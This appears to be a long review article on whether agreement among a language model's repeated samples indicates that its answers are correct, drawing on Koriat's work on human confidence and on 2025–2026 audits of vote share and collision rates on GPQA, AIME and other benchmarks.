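To test this, Koriat asked 120 students 62 questions that most people get right and 62 that most people get wrong, with the two groups roughly matched for how many people agreed on the answer. Accuracy was 68.6% on the first group and 31.0% on the second, but average confidence was 70% on both. Confidence was lowest on questions that about half of the students got right, and it rose as that share moved toward either extreme. The AUROC, here the probability that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one, was 0.600 for the first group, 0.432 for the second and 0.516 for all the questions combined. It was 0.674 on a comparison set chosen to represent its subject.

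Some test sets are made hard by discarding the questions that most test-takers get right, which removes the questions on which confidence is informative. GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro were both filtered this way. On such sets, confidence should be a poorer guide to accuracy for anyone who makes the same mistakes as the test-takers whose answers were used to filter the questions.

Hard questions don't always mislead people. On a two-option question that nobody knows anything about, accuracy will be near 50%, and Koriat's 2008 results suggest that confidence then has almost no relation to accuracy. Confidence is a reason to doubt an answer only on questions where people tend to make the same mistake.

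### The hard-easy effect

In the 2008 experiment, accuracy was 58 points lower on the questions people mostly got wrong than on those they mostly got right, but confidence was only 9 points lower. This is an example of the *hard-easy effect*, which Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff described in 1977. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and are often slightly underconfident on easy ones. The effect concerns calibration, so it can occur even when people are more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

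Some researchers attribute the effect partly to regression to the mean, a statistical artifact. Suppose accuracy and confidence both average 70% over a set of questions, but confidence is noisy and rises by only 4 points for every 10-point rise in accuracy. Questions with 40% accuracy will then receive 58% confidence, and questions with 95% accuracy will receive 80%. People will look overconfident by 18 points on the hard questions and underconfident by 15 points on the easy ones, although they have no general tendency toward either.

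Another explanation is that researchers include too many misleading questions. Koriat recounts that the effect disappeared in some studies when researchers selected questions at random, but others still found it in representative sets. The dispute matters for theories of human bias, but it matters less for someone deciding whether to trust an answer, because the gap on hard questions is just as large whatever its cause. Regression also doesn't explain Koriat's reversal, because noise in confidence can weaken its correlation with accuracy toward zero but can't make the correlation negative.

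### Stated confidence in language models

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tests for the hard-easy effect in eleven models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model had to state the probability that its answer was right. Across all the question sets, stated confidence averaged 88% and accuracy averaged 79%.

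The researchers also built a test called LifeEval, which let them vary difficulty without changing the type of question. Each question gives the sex of an American and an age that the person has already reached. The model estimates the person's age at death and gives the probability that the estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables give the actual probability for any estimate, so the researchers did not have to infer difficulty from the models' mistakes.

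| Margin allowed | Average stated confidence | Actual probability of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year (hardest) | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years (easiest) | 80.5% | 92.0% |

This design rules out two of the objections to the human studies, because it contains no trick questions and luck cannot make a question look harder than it is. It does not rule out regression in the broader sense, meaning that confidence responds too weakly to difficulty. Michael and colleagues consider this kind of regression the simplest explanation.

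Stated confidence followed the actual probability more closely in the five reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, than in the six others. The average correlations were 0.94 and 0.48. Some of this advantage may come from memory, because the life tables are public. An automated check found strong signs that DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had used specific values from the tables in about 71% of their responses. The hard-easy effect remained in the responses with no such signs, but only 45 of those came from DeepSeek-R1 and 35 from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

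*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) also found that three older models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, using ordinary exam questions. The models' stated confidence varied less with difficulty than people's does. When GPT-4o gave its confidence along with its answer, its calibration error was 2.9 points on high-school biology, where it was 95% accurate, and 48.5 points on GPQA chemistry, where it was 35% accurate.

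Neither study measured how vote share changes with difficulty, and stated confidence can be very different from vote share. A model might answer 79 in all 20 samples of a LifeEval question and correctly give that answer a 10% chance of being within one year. Its vote share would be 1.0, while its well-calibrated stated confidence would be 0.1. The hard-easy effect in stated confidence is therefore only indirect evidence about agreement between samples.

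### From people to samples of one model

The sampling part of Koriat's model fits a language model better than it fits a person. A language model's samples are drawn without memory of earlier answers, and researchers can count them directly. With a person, researchers have to infer the considerations from the same choices that those considerations are meant to explain.

The negative correlation does not carry over directly to votes. Koriat compared individual right and wrong answers, including right answers from the minority. A vote produces only one answer per question, so on questions where the majority is wrong, there are no right answers to compare. Votes have to be compared across questions, and in that comparison even Koriat's deliberately misleading set gives some reason to trust agreement. More than 90% of the students agreed on eight of the 105 questions, and they were right on seven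 of them, though eight questions are too few for a reliable estimate.

A group of students also has more varied knowledge than repeated samples from one model. One of the misleading questions in 2008 was whether the capital of Australia is Sydney or Canberra, and Koriat recalls a participant who knew the answer because he had lived in Canberra for most of his life. Twenty samples from one model all come from the same training, so none can add separate experience of this kind. In this respect, agreement among people is more like agreement among different models.

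The two-option format limits the comparison most. With two options, a question has only one wrong answer, so 20% accuracy means 80% agreement on that answer. This is why confidence in Koriat's experiments could rise again as accuracy fell below 50%. On a free-form problem, wrong answers can differ from one another, so low accuracy doesn't have to mean strong agreement.

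## Audits of vote share on hard benchmarks

Koriat had to infer agreement from people's choices, but researchers can count it in a language model's samples. Several audits from 2026 did this on questions with known answers and reported enough figures to calculate a/b, the factor by which strong agreement multiplies the odds that an answer is right.

### GPT-4.1 on graduate science questions

Ding's audit uses 265,000 samples from three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (nano, mini and the full model). Fifty-three students in a graduate computer science course collected the samples for an assignment. Each student compared two conditions on the same questions, drawing 50 samples per question under each condition. Some compared nano with mini, others mini with the full model, and the rest mini with and without chain-of-thought prompting. The questions came from GPQA Diamond and the AIME.

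The rank correlation between vote share and the correctness of the plurality answer was positive in all 12 combinations of condition and test, ranging from 0.20 to 0.59. A user deciding whether to accept an answer needs to know how often answers with high vote shares are correct. Ding sets the threshold for strong agreement at a vote share of 0.8. The last three columns below are calculated from Ding's published rates for GPQA Diamond.

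| Model | Right overall | Right, given strong agreement | Strong agreement when right (a) | Strong agreement when wrong (b) | Factor (a/b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 40% | 50% | 63% | 42% | 1.5 |
| Mini, paired with nano | 51% | 57% | 75% | 59% | 1.3 |
| Mini, paired with chain of thought | 52% | 61% | 69% | 48% | 1.4 |
| Mini with chain of thought | 58% | 72% | 73% | 39% | 1.9 |
| Mini, paired with GPT-4.1 | 52% | 64% | 76% | 47% | 1.6 |
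| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 52% | 83% | 71% | 1.2 |

An entry is one runner's 50 samples on one question. GPT-4.1 reached strong agreement on 77% of its entries, and the agreed answer was wrong in 48% of those. Agreement raised the chance of a right answer by only four percentage points for GPT-4.1, compared with 14 for mini with chain of thought.

The factor for mini without chain of thought ranges from 1.3 to 1.6 across three rows because different runners used different prompts and questions, so only comparisons within a pair are safe. In the last pair, moving from mini to GPT-4.1 raised a by 7 points and b by 24, so most of the larger model's extra agreement was on wrong answers. Adding chain of thought to mini, by contrast, raised a slightly and lowered b.

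The figures for GPT-4.1 are also uncertain. The 95% interval for its error rate under strong agreement runs from 40% to 56%, so the true factor could be 1. Vote share as a whole carries some information, since the interval for its correlation with correctness (0.07 to 0.33) excludes zero. Ding chose the comparison between GPT-4.1 and mini after seeing earlier results and did not know which model snapshots the runners had used. In a repeat on 48 questions with known snapshots, GPT-4.1 again showed more agreement (an average vote share of 0.89, against 0.82 for mini) at the same accuracy, but the difference between the models in how well agreement tracked correctness was too small to distinguish from chance.

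Many of the errors with high agreement recurred when different people ran the same questions. On 28% of the GPQA questions given to GPT-4.1, everyone who tried the question got a vote share of at least 0.8 with no more than 30% of samples correct. They used different prompts, so an unlucky batch of samples cannot be the main explanation. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* divides agreement on wrong answers into the part that a model's answer preference on each question can explain and the part it cannot.

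Agreement was more useful for saving computation. In Ding's simulation, a rule that stops sampling once the answers agree needed an average of 19.8 samples per question instead of 50 and had the same error rate, as would be expected if the vote settles quickly whether or not it is right. Using agreement to decide which model should answer did not work. Sending mini's and nano's low-agreement questions to a larger model gave at most 36% accuracy, while using mini for every question gave 40%.

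### Integer answers and lettered options

Agreement was more informative on the AIME than on GPQA in all six conditions, with correlations ranging from 0.31 to 0.59 on the AIME and from 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA. Accuracy was lower on the AIME in all six conditions, so agreement does not simply become less informative as accuracy falls.

These correlations understate the difference. A rank correlation with a yes-or-no outcome cannot reach 1, and its maximum is lower when few answers are right. If p is the share of right plurality answers and ρ is the correlation, the corresponding AUROC is approximately

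1/2 + ρ / (2√(3p(1 − p))).

This gives AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.72 for GPQA and 0.74 to 0.87 for the AIME, though tied vote shares make the true values slightly lower. On the AIME, a right plurality answer therefore usually had a higher vote share than a wrong one, even in the least favorable condition. GPT-4.1's plurality answers were right less often on the AIME (17%) than on GPQA (48%), but its AUROC was higher on the AIME (about 0.74 versus 0.62).

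The most likely reason is the number of possible wrong answers. Ding found that confident errors on the AIME were often spread over many integers, whereas a GPQA question has only three wrong options. The range of difficulty within an AIME paper may also contribute. If a model's samples agree on the routine problems and scatter on the hard ones, the AUROC will be high even if agreement predicts little about correctness among problems of equal difficulty. Ding's data cannot separate these explanations, because the two tests differ in subject, format and spread of difficulty.

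Samples on multiple-choice questions can also agree because of the order of the options. The options appear in the same order for every sample, so a model's preference for a position can raise agreement whatever the question. To check for this, Ding drew 50 samples on each of 48 GPQA questions with the options in their original order and again in two random orders. Mini's plurality answer had the same content in all three orders on only 35% of questions, and GPT-4.1's on 56%. Both models chose option D about 15% of the time, whatever its content. Mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29% after shuffling, although with so few questions the intervals overlap. Part of the vote share on a multiple-choice test therefore reflects the order of the options, and drawing more samples in one order cannot reveal this.

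### The same questions with Claude models

Ding repeated the measurement on 48 GPQA questions with three models from Anthropic, drawing 10 samples per question. The largest, Claude Opus 4.7, reached strong agreement on 88% of questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of its strongly agreed answers. Overall accuracy was 58% for Opus and 63% for Sonnet, so strong agreement multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 1.3 for Opus and 2.3 for Sonnet.

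These results don't establish that sample agreement is least informative for the most capable model in a family. Opus was no more accurate than Sonnet here, and Ding could not control the sampling temperature. A score of 58% is far below what leading models reach on GPQA Diamond when they reason at length, so the check probably describes quick answers. The results better support the finding that models from two companies can both be very consistent on questions they get wrong.

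Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three Claude models, and GPT-4.1 missed 15 of the same questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, about twice the rate expected from how often each model picks each letter. On six of the 46 questions that both sets of runs covered, all four models were wrong. For one of these, the key gives B and every model answered D. Ding notes that a minority of GPQA questions seem ambiguous or mislabelled, in which case some of the "errors" with strong agreement are correct answers.

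### Two small models and a failed gate

Bahuguna tested two small non-reasoning models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, on GPQA Diamond. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama, even though it raised both models' average accuracy. Bahuguna formed four hypotheses on 47 of the questions, registered them with fixed thresholds, and tested them on the other 151, where all four passed.

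Voting lowers accuracy on a question when the plurality answer is wrong but some samples are right. Qwen's plurality answer was wrong on 63% of questions, which mostly explains why voting hurt it on 56.6% of them. If a model's most frequent answers were unrelated to the correct ones, its plurality answer would be right on a quarter of four-option questions, and voting would hurt it on nearly all the rest, or close to 75% of the total. Llama is close to this case, since its single samples were right 27.3% of the time.

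The link between agreement and accuracy is the more informative result.

| Vote share | Qwen questions | Qwen plurality right | Llama questions | Llama plurality right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 56 | 33.9% | 79 | 30.4% |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 83 | 27.7% | 84 | 33.3% |
| 0.75 to 1.00 | 59 | 52.5% | 35 | 28.6% |

For Qwen, agreement was uninformative below 0.75, but agreement above 0.75 nearly doubled the odds of a right answer, the same factor as for GPT-4.1 mini with chain of thought. Llama's three groups are within a few points of one another, as expected of a model whose accuracy is close to chance. Its results are therefore not evidence that agreement stops working on hard questions for a model that does better than chance on them.

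Bahuguna then tested a gate, a rule that uses agreement to decide how many samples to draw. The gate drew eight samples and accepted their most common answer if it had at least 75% of the votes. Otherwise, it took a vote of 64 samples. It scored 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, compared with 36.9% and 31.3% for always using 64 samples. None of the 22 settings tried did meaningfully better.

The gate's failure is weak evidence about whether agreement tracks correctness, because the design gave the gate almost no chance to improve accuracy. If six of eight samples agree, a vote of 64 will nearly always choose the same answer, so both branches return it. To avoid the harm from voting, a rule would have to detect questions where the majority is wrong and handle them differently, such as by using a single sample or a stronger model. The gate did save samples, using 40 per question for Qwen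 and 46 for Llama.

The first version of the paper said this gate and a second one failed because confidence does not track correctness. Later versions withdraw that explanation. The second gate used token entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Bahuguna averaged it over whole responses of about 600 tokens, only one of which was the answer, so the average mostly measured how predictable the prose was.

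Confidence at the answer token did not help to choose between samples either. Even when a Qwen sample disagreed with the plurality, the model typically gave its chosen letter odds of hundreds of millions to one over the next option. The reasoning seems to have settled the choice before the model writes the letter. Across questions, the margin over the next option exceeded a high threshold slightly more often in correct samples (82%) than in incorrect ones (76%), but Bahuguna could not detect any difference among samples of the same question. Neither result explains why agreement itself is a poor guide to accuracy.

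Neither Ding nor Bahuguna selected questions by the audited model's own accuracy, so the circularity problem does not affect their choice of questions. Both audits lack an easy group in the same format. GPQA Diamond is not uniformly hard for Qwen, which got at least 95% or at most 5% of its samples right on 45 of the 198 questions. The audits show that agreement is a weak sign of accuracy on a difficult test, but they can't show that it becomes weaker as difficulty rises.

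### Comparing easy and hard questions

One of the few studies to make that comparison, *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026), tests agents, which are models that take a series of actions with tools before answering. Mehta ran four models 10 times on each of 200 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several encyclopedia articles. The agents could search for titles, retrieve an article and give an answer. Mehta counted the distinct sequences of actions across the 10 runs and called a question consistent if there were at most two and inconsistent if there were at least four.

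Overall, accuracy was 18 to 45 percentage points higher on consistent questions than on inconsistent ones, depending on the model. Mehta then sorted the questions by their average accuracy across all four models. The table gives accuracy on consistent questions minus accuracy on inconsistent ones, in percentage points.

| Difficulty group | Questions | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
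|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 132 | +11.2 | +6.8 | −0.5 | +16.5 |
| Medium | 32 | +6.7 | +15.0 | +6.4 | +34.3 |
| Hard | 36 | −5.6 | +8.9 | −5.8 | −4.2 |
| Hard, lenient grading | 36 | +8.9 | +16.1 | +9.7 | +11.5 |

On hard questions, three of the four models were less accurate when they behaved consistently. This reversal is fragile because each model had only 9 to 20 consistent hard questions, and a change of about one question would erase it. It also depends on the grading. The original rule accepted an answer only if it contained the key's text or the key contained it, so it marked "Pasek and Paul" wrong because the key had "Pasek & Paul". When Mehta instead accepted answers that shared enough words with the key, all four models were more accurate when they behaved consistently.

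Grading errors are especially misleading among hard questions. If the grader rejects a right answer because of its wording, the question looks hard, and a model that reliably gives that answer looks consistently wrong. Mehta judged that about 30% of the consistent errors on hard questions were such cases. Only one person made those judgements, but the problem applies to any study that uses graded answers to decide which questions are hard. Each model also contributed a quarter of the difficulty score used to sort its own questions, so the sorting is still partly circular.

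The rest of the table is more reliable and may matter more. For every model, the difference was smaller within the easy group than overall, falling from 26 points to about zero for Claude and from 33 to 7 for GPT-5. Much of the apparent value of consistency came from separating easy questions from hard ones, so consistency is less informative to a user who already knows that a question is hard.

Two runs can reach the same answer through different searches, so consistency of actions differs from vote share. Mehta tested agreement on answers over the whole set but did not report it by difficulty group. Answering only when three runs gave the same answer raised accuracy from 74% to 82% on single runs to between 87% and 88% for Llama, Claude and GPT-5, which then answered 54% to 62% of the questions. The same rule raised Gemini's accuracy by only about one point.

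The decline is much steeper on medical questions. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) looks at questions on which eight candidate answers all agree. On three standard medical tests, between 13% and 22% of these unanimous answers were wrong. On MedXpertQA, a test for specialists, the eight answers agreed about half as often (on 29% of questions), and 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

The fall is too large for anyone to trust unanimity on the specialist test, but these figures alone cannot show whether it happened because fewer answers were right overall or because unanimity became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. If 15% of all plurality answers on MedXpertQA were right, unanimity would raise the chance of a right answer to 21% and multiply the odds by 1.5, about what it did for nano on GPQA. If 21% were right overall, unanimous answers would be no more likely to be right than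 plurality answers in general.

On the three standard tests, the researchers retrieved documents that argued against each unanimous answer and asked the model again. The majority answer changed for 14% to 27% of the wrong answers but only 3% to 6% of the right ones. Merely telling the model to argue the other side changed none of the 746 answers tested, so the useful information came from the documents, which repeated sampling does not supply.

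### Measurements on newer models

The models in the two GPQA audits are far behind the strongest ones of late 2026. The GPT-4.1 snapshot dates from April 2025, and its plurality answers were right on about half of Ding's GPQA entries. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on GPQA Diamond, which leaves about seven wrong answers, too few to repeat the audit. Ding also left out models trained to reason at length. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) addresses this gap by comparing models with reasoning on and off.

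Voting can still correct occasional mistakes on questions that are easy for a strong model. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) drew five samples on each of 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. Six large reasoning models gave the same answer all five times on 89% to 95% of questions. GPT-5's first sample was wrong on about 28 questions, and the vote corrected 18 of them without introducing new errors, so most of its mistakes on this test were inconsistent across samples. GPT-5's results therefore only partly support Ku's conclusion that the models' errors are deterministic and that voting cannot fix them. That conclusion better describes the 10 or so questions that the vote still got wrong.

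Professional finance exams are somewhat harder for recent models. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were right 91% of the time. The researchers altered each question in ten ways, for example by paraphrasing it, translating it or reordering its options, rather than resampling a fixed prompt. They made three versions for each type of alteration, then measured agreement among the answers to the original and the three versions.

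| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency of at least 0.8 | 19,579 | 1,213 |
| Consistency below 0.8 | 1,577 | 801 |

High consistency was about 1.5 times as common on right answers (93%) as on wrong ones (60%). This ratio is in the middle of the range for GPT-4.1 mini on GPQA, even though the finance models were right nearly twice as often. With this ratio, highly consistent answers are 94% right when overall accuracy is 91%, but would be only 61% right if overall accuracy were 50%. The methods are too different for a close comparison, but the difference in overall accuracy could explain most of why agreement is reliable on finance exams and unreliable on GPQA.

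Zhang, Gondara and Novikova also compared two levels of the Chartered Financial Analyst exam. The share of errors with high consistency rose from 48% on Level 1 to 58% on the harder Level 2. The error rate rose only from about 8% to 9%, so the levels differed little in difficulty for these models. Each question also appears in the data many times in altered forms, which makes the sample look larger than it is.

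Free-form answers do not always scatter. In the same study, 83% of the errors on FinQA, where the answer is a number calculated from a financial table, were highly consistent. That was more than on any of the other three tests, which were all multiple-choice. The model may misread a table the same way in every sample, such as by using the wrong year's row, and so give the same wrong number each time. Wrong or differently rounded entries in the answer key would produce the same pattern.

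The most recent measurement is in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which mainly studies models that choose among given options without writing out their reasoning. For comparison, it also tested six general language models, including GPT-6.1-sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The 1,700 questions came from SuperGPQA and law exams, and each had between 4 and 32 options. The general models scored roughly 56% to 72%. Each model answered every question eight times, once with the options in their original order, once in reverse order and six times in random orders.

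GPT-6.1-sol chose the same option in all eight orders on 80.9% of the questions and was right on 78.5% of those. It gave the same wrong answer every time on nearly 300 questions. None of the six models scored much above 72%, so GPT-6.1-sol's unanimous answers had at least about 1.4 times the odds of being right that its answers had overall.

The options changed position, so a preference for one position cannot explain these unanimous errors. GPT-6.1-sol was also much less sensitive to order than Ding's models. Reversing the options changed its choice on 170 of the 1,700 questions (10%), but another recent model, GLM-5.3-Flash, changed its choice on 620. Song and colleagues ran the models at low reasoning effort, so the results may not hold when the same models reason for longer.

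*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) tested three open reasoning models, the largest with 30 billion parameters, on 150 contest mathematics problems from 2025 and 2026. A vote over 16 samples was right 78.4% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer appeared among the samples in only 43% of cases, so counting the votes differently could not have corrected most of the errors.

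Ma and Zhang then drew eight more samples from the same model. When the original vote was wrong, the most common outcome was that no single answer appeared in at least five of the eight. Strong agreement on a wrong answer was thus the exception on these problems, as Ding's AIME results suggest. These models scored far higher than GPT-4.1 had on the AIME, so the pattern is not limited to models that fail most contest problems.

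The same experiment compared taking more samples with solving the problem by a different method. The models wrote eight programs to compute the answer, and the researchers replaced the original vote if at least six programs agreed on a different answer. This corrected 2.6 answers per 100 and introduced no observed errors. Applying the same threshold to eight more written solutions changed very few answers in either direction. The numbers are small, and programs can be wrong too, but agreement between two methods seems to provide information that more samples from one method do not.

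### Questions that the strongest models still fail

An audit of frontier models would need questions that those models often get wrong, many samples on each question, and a record of the wrong answers. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this. Its 49 contributors wrote 100 questions in research-level mathematics, and in May 2026 three leading models attempted each question 20 times.

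| Model | Right in at least 10 runs | Right in 1 to 9 runs | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54 | 21 | 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 | 28 | 56 |

A plurality vote would be right on the questions in the first column, apart from possible ties, and wrong on those in the last. In the middle column, the result depends on whether the wrong answers coincide. For Claude, that column contains 28 of the 44 questions it solved at least once, so voting could give it an accuracy anywhere from about 16% to 44%. The published counts include the number of correct runs but not the wrong answers, so they can't narrow that range or show how often the models agreed on a mistake. Many runs also ended without an answer (31% for GPT-5.5 and 58% for Gemini), and vote shares for these questions would depend on how researchers counted those runs.

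The questions were also selected partly because some models failed them. A contributor could submit a question only if at most three of five models solved it on a single attempt, and those five included the three that later made 20 attempts. By September 2026, a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, with access to web search and code execution, had solved 91 of the 100 questions on a single attempt, and only one question remained that no model had solved.

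Wrong answer keys are a growing problem for these audits. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) finds incorrect or physically impossible reference answers for 16 of the 99 physics questions it examines from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult expert-written questions. After a review of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, Epoch AI revised 135 of 350 problems and removed 12 more. Stump and colleagues corrected four of their own answers after seeing the models' attempts, and three of the corrections matched GPT-5.5 Pro's answers.

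Errors in the answer key make up a larger share of a model's apparent failures as the model improves. Suppose that 5% of a test's listed answers are wrong. A model that gets half of the other questions right will fail about 48% of the test because of its own mistakes and 5% because of the key, so about one apparent failure in ten is a key error. For a model that gets 95% of the other questions right, the two causes are almost equal. When the key is wrong, a strong model is likely to give the same correct answer in most samples, and an audit would record that answer as a confident mistake. Unless researchers check the key independently, agreement can look least trustworthy on these questions.

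## Whether wrong answers to hard problems coincide

Agreement was more informative on the AIME than on GPQA Diamond in Ding's audit, probably because wrong answers to AIME problems coincide less often. The collision rate can test this explanation directly because it is computed only from wrong samples, whereas vote share mixes right and wrong ones.

### The collision rate and the vote

Suppose a model answers an AIME problem eight times and is right twice. Of the six wrong samples, three give 113, two give 131 and one gives 87. If n is the number of wrong samples and nₐ is the number that give the wrong answer a, then

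collision rate = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

The collision rate here is (3·2 + 2·1 + 1·0) / (6·5) = 8/30, or 0.27. It would be 1 if all six wrong samples gave the same answer and 0 if they all differed. The rate is undefined for questions with fewer than two wrong samples, including those the model always gets right.

The collision rate limits the share of the most common wrong answer. Over many samples, the rate approaches the sum of the squared shares of the wrong answers. If the most common wrong answer makes up a fraction m of the wrong samples, that sum is between m² and m, so m is between the collision rate and its square root. If a single sample is right with probability p, the most common wrong answer makes up a fraction (1 − p)m of all samples. The right answer therefore wins a vote over many samples when p is greater than m/(1 + m).

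| Collision rate | Leading wrong answer's share of wrong samples | Accuracy needed to win the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 14% to 37% | 12% to 27% |
| 0.38 | 38% to 62% | 28% to 38% |
| 0.65 | 65% to 81% | 39% to 45% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% |

The exact threshold within each range depends on how the remaining wrong samples divide among answers. When a model is right 30% of the time, the correct answer still wins the vote at a collision rate of 0.14 but loses at 0.65.

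Agreement between samples cannot reveal an error that every sample repeats. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, collected errors that recurred in all 15 samples for a question and mixed them with right answers. A score based on how much the samples disagreed had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on these mixtures, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 when the errors varied between samples. The low scores follow from how the researchers chose the errors, since no right answer can be more consistent than a unanimous wrong one. The practical importance of this result depends on how common such errors are.

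### Reasoning switched on and off

In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Asaad Althoubi measured collision rates in an experiment that changes only whether a model reasons before it answers. Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba, has an optional reasoning mode. The model uses the same weights with the mode on or off, so a difference between the two cannot come from model size or training data. Althoubi tested the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions in both modes, along with four other models. He drew eight samples from each on 1,171 questions, for a total of 74,944 samples, half of them from Qwen3.

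The first two columns of figures below give single-sample accuracy for the 8B model. The rest are collision rates.

| Test set | 8B accuracy, off | 8B accuracy, on | 8B collisions, off | 8B collisions, on | 32B collisions, off | 32B collisions, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84% | 96% | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AMC | 64% | 90% | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| AIME | 19% | 72% | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
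| MMLU-Pro | 76% | 83% | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| GPQA Diamond | 50% | 63% | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |

Collisions rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.13. If reasoning had no effect, the probability of ten rises out of ten would be about 0.001. That figure overstates the evidence somewhat, because the comparisons come from only two models and five tests, so they are not fully independent. Six of the ten differences have a 95% interval that excludes zero.

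Reasoning also changes which questions enter the average. On MATH-500, the 8B model gave two or more wrong answers to 117 questions without reasoning and to 25 with it. Those 25 might be more misleading than the rest, so Althoubi repeated the comparison on questions where the model gave at least two wrong answers both with and without reasoning. Collisions rose in all nine comparisons that had enough questions, by a median of 0.12. The tenth, AMC with the 32B model, had only seven such questions, so the jump from 0.16 to 0.59 in the table deserves little weight. The other mathematics tests also had few matched questions (12 to 28). The evidence is strongest on GPQA, where 94 questions qualified for the 8B model and 77 for the 32B.

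With reasoning, the number of distinct answers the 8B model gave on MATH-500 also fell, from 522 to 339. This is weaker evidence of concentration than it appears, because the number of wrong samples fell from about 620 to about 170, and fewer wrong samples produce fewer distinct answers even if they match each other no more often.

The four other models fit the pattern on MATH-500. Althoubi predicted that collision rates there would be above 0.45 for models with reasoning and below 0.45 for models without it. All eight matched the prediction, counting each Qwen3 mode as a model. On GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the collision rates of the two groups overlapped, which shows why comparing the same model with and without reasoning is the better test.

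The experiment doesn't show why reasoning concentrates errors. A plausible explanation is that longer reasoning lets a model catch careless slips, which differ from sample to sample, but not misunderstandings, which recur.

### Why voting lost little

Althoubi found that reasoning barely reduced the usefulness of voting overall, even though it made the model's wrong answers agree more. Voting risks choosing a wrong answer mainly on questions where fewer than half of the samples are right, which Althoubi calls the danger zone. Averaged over the ten comparisons, reasoning reduced the danger zone from 36.9% of questions to 13.6%, so wrong answers could win the vote on far fewer questions.

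The tests differed greatly, which the average does not show. For the 8B model, the danger zone shrank from 80% to 17% of AIME problems, but only from 47% to 34% of GPQA questions. Reasoning therefore protected the vote much less on GPQA, where wrong answers already coincided often.

Inside the danger zone, the plurality vote can still pick the right answer if some samples are right and the wrong ones differ from one another. The 8B model's plurality answer was right on 13% of these questions with reasoning off and 7% with reasoning on. For the 32B model, the figures were 20% and 15%. Accuracy would fall in this way if wrong answers coincided more often with reasoning on, but few questions were in the danger zone, and across all eight models the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

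On MATH-500, voting over eight samples instead of using one removed about a quarter of the errors, both for models with reasoning and for those without. Accuracy rose by an average of 3.5 percentage points for the models without reasoning and only 1.1 points for those with it, because the reasoning models had fewer errors to correct.

Althoubi also offers these results as an explanation for Bahuguna's unexplained finding that agreement didn't predict when voting would help. They can't be the whole explanation, because neither of Bahuguna's models had a reasoning mode. A more direct reason is that collision rates on GPQA were above 0.6 even without reasoning, as the table shows.

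How much reasoning weakened agreement as a warning sign also depended on the test. On MMLU-Pro, reasoning lowered the AUROC for agreement from 0.85 to 0.72 for the 8B model and from 0.87 to 0.77 for the 32B model. On GPQA, the AUROC stayed near 0.74 for the 8B model and 0.77 for the 32B model, although collisions rose by about the same amount on both tests.

### Collisions on easier and harder tests

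In Althoubi's table, errors were more scattered on the AIME than on MATH-500, the easier of these two open-ended mathematics tests. Without reasoning, the 8B model was right on 84% of MATH-500 samples and 19% of AIME samples, and its collision rate was 0.38 on MATH-500 and 0.14 on the AIME. The collision rate was lower on the AIME for both model sizes, with and without reasoning.

This comparison is less clean than the one between modes because it includes only questions with at least two wrong samples. For the 8B model without reasoning, that is 117 of the 500 MATH-500 questions but roughly nine in ten AIME problems. The MATH-500 figure therefore describes the minority of problems that the model struggles with, on a test it can mostly solve. A large share of these problems are likely to involve tempting traps or errors in the answer key or grading, which make the same "wrong" answer recur.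 The difference between 0.38 and 0.14 is therefore partly due to selection, and some of it might remain even if the two tests were equally hard.

A comparison within one test avoids part of this problem. In *Is Discrete Difficulty Sufficient?*, Yeom, Park and colleagues (2026) drew 40 samples from each of four small models on problems from the MATH training set, which humans had labeled for difficulty from 1 to 5. For every model, the number of distinct answers increased with difficulty and was higher when the model was wrong than when it was right. The answer format is the same at every level, and the labels were not based on the models' mistakes. But the number of distinct answers also increases when a model simply makes more mistakes, and a model can give many rare wrong answers while still repeating one wrong answer very often. The result is evidence that answers scatter more on harder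 mathematics, but it does not show how often wrong answers coincide at each level.

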